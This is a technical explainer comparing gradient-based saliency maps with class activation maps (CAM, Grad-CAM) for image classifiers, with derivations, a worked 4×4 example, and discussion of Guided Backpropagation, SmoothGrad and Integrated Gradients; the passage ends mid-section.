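# Saliency maps versus activation maps: what each gradient shows and when to use which

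## What the two kinds of map are and what is asked of them

Saliency maps and activation maps show which parts of an image matter to an image classifier's decision. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that scores a photograph for every class on a fixed list, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Viewers lay the map over the photograph, and its brightness or colour shows how much each spot matters for one of those scores. People want these maps because the classifier gives no reasons for its scores, and the reasons are hard to find in the millions of numbers that make up a network. A correct "greyhound" may be based on the dog or on the lawn behind it.

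Both kinds of map can be computed from gradients, which measure how much a score changes in response to small changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes a saliency map by taking the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map (CAM), which is computed at a late layer and requires a particular network design. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used gradients to remove that requirement, and Grad-CAM is now the standard activation map.

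### From pixels to class scores

The convolutional networks discussed here take in a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 × 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides a set of filters over this grid. A filter is a small block of weights, 7 × 7 pixels in the network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of sums for one filter is a feature map, and each value in it is an activation. Training on labelled images sets the weights, so nobody picks the patterns by hand.

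A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. Every few layers, pooling shrinks the feature maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The next convolutional layer takes these smaller maps as input and detects combinations of the patterns that earlier layers detected.

The grid gets coarser as the number of feature maps grows. VGG-16, a network used in many studies of heatmaps, starts with 64 feature maps of 224 × 224 cells. Its pooling layers cut the side of the grid to 112, 56, 28 and 14, according to *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (2024), and the last convolutional layers produce 512 feature maps of 14 × 14. One more pooling step reduces these to 7 × 7. A cell in a 14 × 14 map corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels, but its value depends on a larger area because every filter along the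 way also took in neighbouring cells.

The patterns that feature maps respond to also change with depth. Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of a feature map over a large set of photographs and projected each one back to the pixels that caused it. In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edge and colour, in the third textures such as mesh, in the fourth dog faces and birds' legs, and in the fifth whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. One feature map in the fifth layer responded most strongly to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. *Deep Nets* (2018), an overview of neural networks in vision research, adds that higher layers are less sensitive to the exact position of a pattern. It also calls the studies that match filters to objects and their parts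 "fairly impressionistic", which is reasonable because a person has to look at the nine pictures and guess what they have in common.

The last step turns the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score. In many networks, fully connected layers do this by mixing all the activations together (6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 of them in Zeiler and Fergus's network), which loses the layout of the image. Other networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean before the final layer. In both cases, a formula called softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

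Both kinds of map normally start from the class score before softmax, because the probability after softmax can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues give this reason when describing a related technique, which generates an image that maximizes the score of one class.

### Gradients and the backward pass

Suppose the score for "greyhound" is 8.00, and raising the red value of one pixel by 0.1 increases it to 8.02. The gradient of the score with respect to that value is about 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. A negative gradient means that the score falls when the value rises. A gradient near zero means that small changes to the value have almost no effect on the score.

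Finding all 150,000 gradients by trial would take 150,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation finds them in one pass from the score back to the image, applying the chain rule layer by layer. If a pixel raises some activation by 2 per unit, and that activation raises the score by 3 per unit, then along this route the pixel raises the score by 6 per unit. The pixel's gradient is the sum over all its routes. Where a ReLU has turned a negative number into zero, a small change to that number has no effect on later layers, so routes through it add zero to the gradient.

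Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but computing a heatmap leaves them fixed. The backward pass produces gradients at every layer it crosses. It reaches the last convolutional layer before the pixels, and there it gives the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM stops at this layer and combines these gradients with the activations. For a saliency map, the pass continues to the image.

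A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Simonyan and colleagues motivate their map with a simpler classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In that classifier, the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel for any image and any change. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they use the gradient as an approximation that holds only near one particular image. The gradient doesn't show how the score would respond to a large change, such as painting out the dog.

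### The two questions

A saliency map shows which pixels would change the class score most if altered slightly. Simonyan and colleagues describe them as the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. They expect these pixels to lie on the object, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on how the network behaves.

An activation map shows where in the image the network detected the features that count toward a given class. Zhou and colleagues treat each feature map as a record of where some visual pattern is present. The activation map is a weighted sum of these feature maps, with weights that depend on the class. In one of their photographs, of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part. A heatmap that changes with the class in this way is called class-discriminative.

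A saliency map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, while an activation map mostly shows where features are present. The two can highlight different regions. A patch of empty sky may have a large gradient because a faint mark there would change the score, even though the sky contains nothing of interest. An activation map is zero wherever every feature map is zero, whatever the gradients are.

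Popular descriptions tend to blur the difference between the two maps. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses the same verb for a different quantity when it explains Grad-CAM as showing where a convolutional layer "looks". The chapter also groups Grad-CAM with methods that tell us whether changing a pixel would change the prediction. That description fits the saliency map well but Grad-CAM poorly, because Grad-CAM multiplies its gradients by activations.

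The two kinds of map are easy to tell apart by eye. A saliency map is typically a scatter of fine bright dots, often denser around the object but with many stray dots elsewhere. *Saliency Maps* compares two of its examples, for a bowl of ramen and an octopus, to the afterimage from staring into the sun. The chapter attributes the graininess to gradients that fluctuate a lot over small distances, which training does nothing to prevent because it rewards correct classification, not smooth gradients. An activation map is usually one or two smooth blobs, often red in the middle and fading to blue. Much of that smoothness comes from the display software, which stretches a grid of perhaps 14 × 14 cells to the size of the photograph and fills in the values between them.

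### Names with more than one meaning

In research on human vision and image processing, "saliency map" has an older meaning. It is a prediction of where people will look first, not an explanation of a classifier. Researchers check these predictions against eye-tracking recordings, and engineers use them to decide, for example, which parts of a video can be compressed more heavily.

Many machine learning writers use "saliency map" for any heatmap that explains a network's output. The chapter *Saliency Maps* uses the term this way and includes Grad-CAM. It lists "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" as other names, and calls the original method of Simonyan and colleagues "Vanilla Gradient". From here on, "saliency map" means only that original kind, the size of the gradient of a class score with respect to each input pixel, and "heatmap" means either a saliency map or an activation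 map.

"Activation map" is just as ambiguous. It often means a single raw feature map, as when Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a weighted combination of "forward activation maps". In this report it always means the weighted sum of feature maps for one class, as in CAM and Grad-CAM.

A raw feature map can be strongly active on something that hardly matters for the class. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the network's output changed. The strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to human faces, but the classification depended on the dog. The weights in an activation map are meant to handle such cases, but whether they succeed has to be tested.

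### Faithfulness, resolution and readability

Faithfulness is how accurately a heatmap shows what the network used to produce its output, whether or not that was the object in the photograph. If a network recognises cows by the meadow they stand in, a faithful map marks the meadow rather than outlining the cow.

Usually nobody knows what the network used. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog next to a book, which VGG-16 labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The saliency map marked the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM marked only the area of the book, which the chapter says "makes no sense at all". The Grad-CAM map may have misrepresented a sensible network, or it may have correctly shown that the network was responding to something odd, and looking harder at the picture will not settle which.

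Resolution is the smallest image detail that a heatmap can separate. A saliency map has a value for every pixel. An activation map has one for every cell of the layer it comes from, and enlarging it adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues' map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes led the network to classify it as a tiger cat. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its features are more primitive. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore chose the last convolutional layers as the best compromise between abstract features and spatial detail. Zhou and colleagues instead altered the networks, removing layers from GoogLeNet so that its final grid measured 14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7.

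Readability is how well a viewer without training in machine learning draws correct conclusions from a heatmap, regardless of whether the viewer likes the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that online workers named the right object more often when shown the less attractive of two gradient pictures.

A map can be easy to read even when it is inaccurate. Passengers read a diagram of a city's underground railway at a glance and change trains at the right station, though its distances and directions are badly wrong. An aerial photograph of the same city gets the distances right and shows every roof, but it is nearly useless for working out where to change trains.

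Selvaraju and colleagues argue that a more faithful visualisation is typically harder to interpret, because a completely faithful explanation would be the full description of the network, which no one could take in. That is true of the extreme case, but we can infer little from it about two heatmaps of the same photograph. Both leave out nearly everything about the network, and one of them may leave out the wrong things. Selvaraju and colleagues themselves claim that Grad-CAM is both more faithful and easier to interpret than earlier methods.

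## How each map is computed

### Deriving the saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues derive the saliency map by replacing the network, for one photograph at a time, with a linear classifier, the simple weighted sum of pixels that motivates their method. If $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers, $w$ the list of weights for a class and $b$ a constant, the class score is

$$S(I) = w^{T} I + b$$

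where $w^{T} I$ stands for the sum of each pixel value times its weight.

For a deep network, the first-order Taylor expansion gives the best linear fit close to one particular image $I_0$:

$$S(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights in this fit are the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixel values at $I_0$, so they differ from one photograph to another. In a network made of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers, the fit is exact for very small changes, because such changes leave every ReLU on the same side of zero. It stops being exact once a change is large enough to switch a ReLU on or off.

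Two more steps turn the gradients into a picture. The first takes the absolute value of each gradient. The second keeps, for each pixel, only the largest of its red, green and blue values:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{q} \left| w_{ijq} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of the pixel and $q$ is the colour. A pixel with gradients of 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.5. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 gradients, which the map reduces to 50,176 values. This suits Simonyan and colleagues' aim of ranking pixels by their influence on the score, but the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower it.

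Simonyan and colleagues made each map in their paper by averaging the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, so a map from a single pass will probably look grainier.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM needs no approximation, but it requires a network in which global average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ the number of cells in a feature map, and $w_k$ the weight that the linear layer gives feature map $k$ for the chosen class. The class score is the weighted sum of the means:

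$$S = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The order of the additions makes no difference to the result, so the sum over feature maps can come first:

$$S = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The expression in brackets is the value of the CAM in cell $(i,j)$. The class score is the mean of the map, so the map divides the whole score among the locations in the image. Zhou and colleagues use a sum instead of a mean, which only changes the scale. They also set the linear layer's constant term to zero because they found it had little to no effect on accuracy.

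The disadvantage of CAM is that most networks of its time had to be rebuilt and retrained. For VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, a pooling layer and a linear layer, then retrained the network on 1.3 million images. Its top-1 error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

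Grad-CAM works on the network as it is. Selvaraju and colleagues replace the weight $w_k$ with the average gradient of the class score over feature map $k$:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In VGG-16, the backward pass produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 gradients at the last convolutional layer, and averaging reduces them to 512 weights. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

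$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much the class score rises, on average over the cells, when feature map $k$ rises by one unit in one cell. It comes from the same linear approximation as the saliency map, but applied only to the layers after the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues also examined the weights using an existing method that names each feature map. For a photograph classified as a book store, the feature maps with the highest weights responded to books and shelves, and those with the lowest responded to sky, road, water and cars.

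The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues expect negative regions to belong to other classes in the photograph. To test the ReLU, they drew a box around the brightest region of each map and counted how often the predicted class or the box was wrong. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Taking the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average made almost no difference (59.96%). The test measures how well the map finds the object, but the network may have relied on other parts of the image.

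Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging gives a map of the regions that count against the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues use such a map to find the regions whose removal would make the network more confident of "cat".

CAM turns out to be a special case of Grad-CAM. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, each activation enters the score multiplied by $w_k / Z$, so

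$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

These gradients are all equal, so their average is also $w_k / Z$. The weighted sum in Grad-CAM is therefore the CAM divided by $Z$, and rescaling the map for display removes this constant.

The right-hand side of the equation contains no $i$, $j$ or activation, so in such a network the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every location within a feature map and for every image. The gradient supplies only one fixed weight per feature map for each class, so all the detail in the resulting map comes from the activations. Reading these weights off the final layer requires no backward pass.

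This design is common. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. In VGG-16, several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them follow the convolutional layers, so the gradient varies from cell to cell and from photograph to photograph. Grad-CAM averages out the variation between cells. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In networks with a pooled head (global average pooling and one linear layer), it gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM.

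### Choice of layer and size of the grid

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, but people usually choose the last one because it offers the best compromise between abstract features and spatial detail. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got steadily worse at locating the object as they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet.

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong et al., 2020) gives a second reason. Features closer to the input are less specific to a class, since an edge may belong to a cat or a sofa. At these layers, the gradient's information about the class is in how the gradient varies across locations, and Grad-CAM's averaging removes that variation.

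In VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid, each cell stands for 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. In a 7 × 7 grid, each cell stands for 32 × 32 pixels. Anything much thinner than a cell is hard to show on such a grid. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is why their map failed to highlight the bicycles in one photograph.

The wider area that each cell draws on grows quickly with depth, because every pooling step doubles the distance between neighbouring cells. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this area is 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of the photograph. Pixels near the middle usually matter more because they reach the cell by more routes, but a dog's collar may still contribute to the value of a bright cell over its ear.

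The display software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of the nearest cells according to distance. It also rescales the map so the highest value becomes 1. After rescaling, a map for a class with a very low score can look as vivid as the map for the top-scoring class.

### A worked example

A network small enough to calculate by hand makes the difference between the two maps visible. Its input is a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black:

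| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network has one convolutional layer with two filters. Each filter moves in steps of two pixels, so it covers the image in four separate 2 × 2 patches and produces a feature map of 2 × 2 cells. The first filter adds up the four pixels of a patch and so measures brightness. The second subtracts the right column of the patch from the left column, which detects edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right. A ReLU follows each filter. The network then averages each feature map and computes the class score as

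$$S = -\,\mathrm{mean}(A^1) + 3\,\mathrm{mean}(A^2)$$

The class could be called "edge with its bright side on the left". Edges of this kind raise the score, and brightness itself lowers it. The first feature map has the values 2, 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.5. The second has 2, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The score is −1.5 + 2.25 = 0.75.

For Grad-CAM, the gradient is −1/4 in every cell of the first feature map and 3/4 in every cell of the second, so these are also the two weights. In the top left cell, the weighted sum is −0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.0. In the top right cell it is −0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

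For the saliency map, the backward pass continues to the pixels. A pixel in the left column of the top left patch affects the score through both filters. The brightness filter contributes −0.25 to its gradient and the edge filter contributes +0.75, for a total of 0.5. For a pixel in the right column, the edge filter contributes −0.75 instead, so the total is −1.0 and its absolute value is 1.0. In the top right and bottom left patches, the ReLU has switched the edge filter off, so only the brightness filter contributes and the gradient is −0.25.

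| Patch | $A^1$ | $A^2$ | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM | Saliency, left column | Saliency, right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The strongest pixels in the saliency map are all black in the input image. The map correctly shows sensitivity, because brightening one of these pixels both adds brightness and weakens an edge. Raising the second pixel of the top row from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.65, as the gradient of −1.0 predicts. The map would mislead a viewer who expects it to mark the bright side of the edge.

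The saliency map also gives the same values to the two patches that contain an edge of the right kind, although the edge at the top left is two pixels tall and the one at the bottom right is only one. This is because the gradient depends on which ReLUs are on, and the same ones are on in both patches. Grad-CAM gives the top left patch twice the value because its activations are twice as large, but it can't show which pixels within the patch matter because it has only one number for all four pixels.

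The example also shows that the gradient can give a wrong estimate of the effect of a large change. Turning both left pixels of the bottom left patch from black to white raises the score to 1.0, because the change creates a new edge and switches the edge filter on. Based on their gradients of −0.25 each, the score should fall by 0.5, to 0.25.

Suppose the network has a second class with the score 2 mean($A^1$) − mean($A^2$), which rises with brightness and falls with edges. Grad-CAM gives 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 for this class, so its maximum moves to the top right patch. The saliency map changes too, but its strongest pixels, now at 0.75, are still the same four black ones. This example uses weights chosen to show the contrast, and other weights could move the saliency map's maximum. But both classes share the same filters and the same active ReLUs, which limits how much the saliency map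 changes with the class, in large networks too.

Enlarging the Grad-CAM map with bilinear interpolation gives the third pixel of the top row a value of 0.25, although that pixel lies in a patch where the map is zero. The value comes entirely from the neighbouring cell.

### Two differences that are easy to confuse

A saliency map uses the gradient at the input pixels. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late convolutional layer and multiplies it by the values at that layer. The choice of layer and the choice of whether to multiply are independent, so there are four combinations. Rebuffi and colleagues describe several published methods in a similar common framework, in which both the gradient alone and the gradient times the values can be computed at any layer.

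| | Gradient alone | Gradient times the values at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | Saliency map | Gradient times Input |
| Last convolutional layer | No common name; uniform if the network has a pooled head | Activation map: HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell, Grad-CAM averages the gradient first |

Gradient times Input multiplies each pixel value by its gradient and keeps the sign. The 2016 paper *Not Just a Black Box* recommends this as an improvement on plain saliency maps and explains the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the example, the four black pixels with the highest values in the saliency map all get zero, because a black pixel's value is zero. The two white pixels at the top left and the one at the bottom right get 0.5 each, and the other three white pixels get −0.25 each.

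Adding up these products within each patch gives 1.0, −0.5, −0.25 and 0.5, the same weighted sums that Grad-CAM had before its ReLU. They match because the filters in the example have no constant terms and the network has a pooled head. More generally, Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM becomes Gradient times Input when applied to the pixels instead of a convolutional layer.

The colour that zero represents depends on how the software prepares the images. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted an average from their network's training images, so zero means an average colour, not black. Multiplying the gradient by the input then suppresses average-coloured pixels, and a black pixel can get a high value.

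The bottom left combination is rarely used because, in a network with a pooled head, the gradient at the last convolutional layer has no spatial pattern of its own. In the example, the largest absolute gradient across the two feature maps is 0.75 in all four cells, and it would be the same for any other image. The common description of Grad-CAM as a gradient computed at a late layer therefore omits the activations, which determine what such a map looks like.

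Comparing a saliency map with a Grad-CAM map doesn't show whether a difference in results comes from Grad-CAM's later layer, its multiplication or both. Separating these effects requires testing at least one of the other two combinations of layer and multiplication, such as Gradient times Input.

### Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Backpropagation aims to make the fine-grained picture cleaner. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it to visualise a network made only of convolutional layers. The method runs the backward pass to the pixels, as for a saliency map, but changes the rule at each ReLU.

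*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares three rules for passing a gradient back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward run. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to project activations back to the pixels, passes the gradient only if the gradient itself is positive, whatever the ReLU's input was. Guided Backpropagation passes it only if both conditions hold. According to Simonyan and colleagues, DeconvNet differs from ordinary backpropagation only in how it treats the ReLU.

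| Rule at the ReLU | A gradient passes if | Result in the 4 × 4 example (left column, right column) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | the ReLU's input was positive | 0.5 and −1.0 in the two edge patches, −0.25 elsewhere |
| DeconvNet | the gradient is positive | 0.75 and −0.75 in all four patches |
| Guided Backpropagation | both are positive | 0.75 and −0.75 in the two edge patches, 0 elsewhere |

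Selvaraju and colleagues describe the aim of Guided Backpropagation as showing the pixels that feature detectors respond to and leaving out those that suppress them. In the example, it produces a cleaner picture, with the edge patches standing out against zeros. But it discards the brightness filter completely because that filter's gradient is negative, so the map doesn't show that brightness lowers the score. Its values are also no longer the gradient of the class score, so they don't predict how the score changes when a pixel changes. Raising the second pixel of the top row by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, but the map's value of −0.75 would predict a drop of only 0.075.

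The gain in sharpness can also be small. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares heatmaps from both methods for ResNet-34 and finds that Guided Backpropagation leaves fewer pixels with high values and gives a "slightly sharper" picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues compute Guided Grad-CAM by enlarging the Grad-CAM activation map to the size of the photograph and multiplying it pixel by pixel by the Guided Backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever either map is zero. If we copy each Grad-CAM value in the example onto the four pixels of its patch, the product is 0.75 and −0.75 in the top left patch, 0.375 and −0.375 in the bottom right patch, and zero in the other two.

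The Grad-CAM paper's main illustration is a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly identical pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer", with both animals in fine detail. Grad-CAM marks only the animal that matches the class, as a blob. The product of the two maps for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, pointy ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog. Using DeconvNet instead of Guided Backpropagation gave similar results, but with visible artefacts.

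Selvaraju and colleagues present Guided Grad-CAM as both detailed and class-discriminative, but each property comes from a different factor. Grad-CAM selects the region, which depends on the class. The detail within it comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose output hardly changed between "tiger cat" and "boxer". The stripes in the picture are weak evidence that the network used stripes to decide on "tiger cat" in particular, because they would appear for any class whose Grad-CAM map covered the cat.

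### Computing cost

A saliency map and a Grad-CAM map each take one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, but Grad-CAM's backward pass is shorter because it usually stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the input. In VGG-16, stopping there avoids nearly all the work of a full backward pass. The fully connected layers perform about 124 million multiplications on a forward pass, compared with roughly 15 billion in the convolutional layers, and the proportions are similar on the backward pass.

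CAM needs no backward pass because its weights are already in the final layer. Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM doesn't need one either in any network where one fully connected layer follows the convolutions. Guided Grad-CAM takes the most computation of the methods described here. It needs a short backward pass with true gradients for Grad-CAM and a full one with the altered rule for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the altered rule for Grad-CAM, but found that the map then distinguished less well between classes.

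Maps for many classes can share one forward pass. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM also need a separate backward pass for each class, whereas CAM needs only one weighted sum of the same feature maps per class.

For a single photograph, these differences rarely matter, since even the slowest of these methods takes only a few times as long as classifying the image. Covering parts of the photograph and recording how the score changes takes much longer, because each position of the cover requires a new forward pass. Matching the resolution of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map would take 196 passes.

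## What mathematics shows about each map

Some limits of the two maps follow from their formulas alone, whatever photographs or training data someone uses.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A saliency map measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. Draelos and Carin explain the distinction with a regression, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the gradients, and they are the same for every input. To explain the output for one input, we need the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$. If $w_1$ is 5 and $x_1$ is 0, the output is sensitive to $x_1$, but $x_1$ contributes nothing to it.

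In a network with ReLUs, the opposite can also happen. Consider the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and setting $x$ to 0 would bring it down to 0, so the whole output depends on $x$. But the function is flat around 2, so the gradient is zero and a saliency map would leave this input black. This is called saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is 0.

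Saturation can occur when a photograph contains more evidence than the network needs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how clearly the front and rear wheels of a car are visible, and the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both are 1, the score is 1, and it would stay at 1 if either wheel were hidden. Both gradients are zero, although hiding both wheels would drop the score to 0.

A dark area in a saliency map means only that small changes there have little effect. The gradient is a reliable test of this. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for small enough changes to one input, the gradient distinguishes without error between models that respond noticeably and models that barely respond.

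### Why saliency maps look noisy

A common explanation for the graininess of saliency maps is that the gradients of deep ReLU networks "shatter". Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) demonstrated shattering in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

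Balduzzi and colleagues' proof counts routes through the network. The gradient is a sum over the open routes, meaning those on which every ReLU is on. They assume that half the ReLUs in each layer are on for any one input, and that a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. A route through $L$ layers is therefore open for one input with probability $1/2^L$ and for both with probability $1/4^L$, so only a fraction $1/2^L$ of the routes open for one input are also open for the other. Because the random weights on different routes are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 with ten layers.

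Residual networks (ResNets) have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and their gradients shatter much more slowly. With batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 for a 100-layer ResNet, or 0.7 if the network also scales down what each layer adds to its shortcut by a factor of ten.

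The theorem doesn't quite establish Draelos and Carin's claim that shattered gradients cause the "white noise" appearance of saliency maps. It applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also compares gradients at the same place in the network for two different inputs, whereas a saliency map shows the gradients at many pixels for a single input. The theorem is better evidence that a saliency map may change a lot when the photograph changes slightly.

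The graininess within one map arises more directly, because neighbouring pixels are multiplied by different weights of the same filter. In the 4 × 4 example, this gave the two columns of a patch gradients of 0.5 and −1.0. Max pooling adds to the graininess because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each block and gives the others zero.

### SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

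SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) helps explain why this might work. According to the paper, each smooth region of a ReLU network corresponds to one pattern of ReLUs that are on and off, and a gradient contains no information about what happens beyond the edge of its region. Noise moves some copies across that edge.

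SmoothGrad only partly solves saturation. For $f$ at $x = 2$, a noisy copy has a gradient of 1 if the noise pushes it below 1, and a gradient of 0 otherwise. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 2% of the copies fall below 1, so the average gradient is about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.16. The result therefore depends on how much noise the user chooses, and it still measures sensitivity, averaged over a neighbourhood instead of taken at a point.

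Integrated Gradients measures contribution relative to a reference image, often a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference $x'$ to the photograph $x$ and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

For the saturated function, let the reference be 0. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full difference between $f(2)$ and $f(0)$. In the wheel example, each wheel gets 0.5.

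The result of Integrated Gradients depends on the reference. With a reference of 1 instead of 0, it gives $x$ a value of 0, because $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ are equal. With a black reference, every black pixel gets a value of 0, because $x_j - x'_j$ is zero. The map would therefore assign 0 to a cat's black fur even if the network used the fur to recognise the cat.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) gives a related example with handwritten digits. It compares two networks that produce the same outputs for the same images, though one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference produces different maps for the two networks, because zero is black in one encoding and white in the other. The maps match if the reference is black in both encodings.

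SmoothGrad also seems to stabilize the map more than Integrated Gradients does. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the map's average sensitivity to small changes in the input was 1.072 for the plain gradient, 0.600 for SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies and 0.947 for Integrated Gradients with 100 steps. This ordering makes sense because SmoothGrad averages over images close to the photograph, while most of the images that Integrated Gradients uses are far from it. At these settings, SmoothGrad needs 50 backward passes and Integrated Gradients needs 100, while the plain gradient needs one.

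### What averaging removes from Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM comes closer to measuring contribution than a saliency map does because it multiplies the averaged gradient by the activations. But in networks without a pooled head, the averaging can assign importance to places that have no effect on the score.

For example, we can keep the two filters used on the 4 × 4 image but replace the pooled head with a linear layer that puts a weight of 3 on the top left cell of the second feature map and zero on every other cell. The score is then 3 × 2 = 6, and it depends only on the top left patch.

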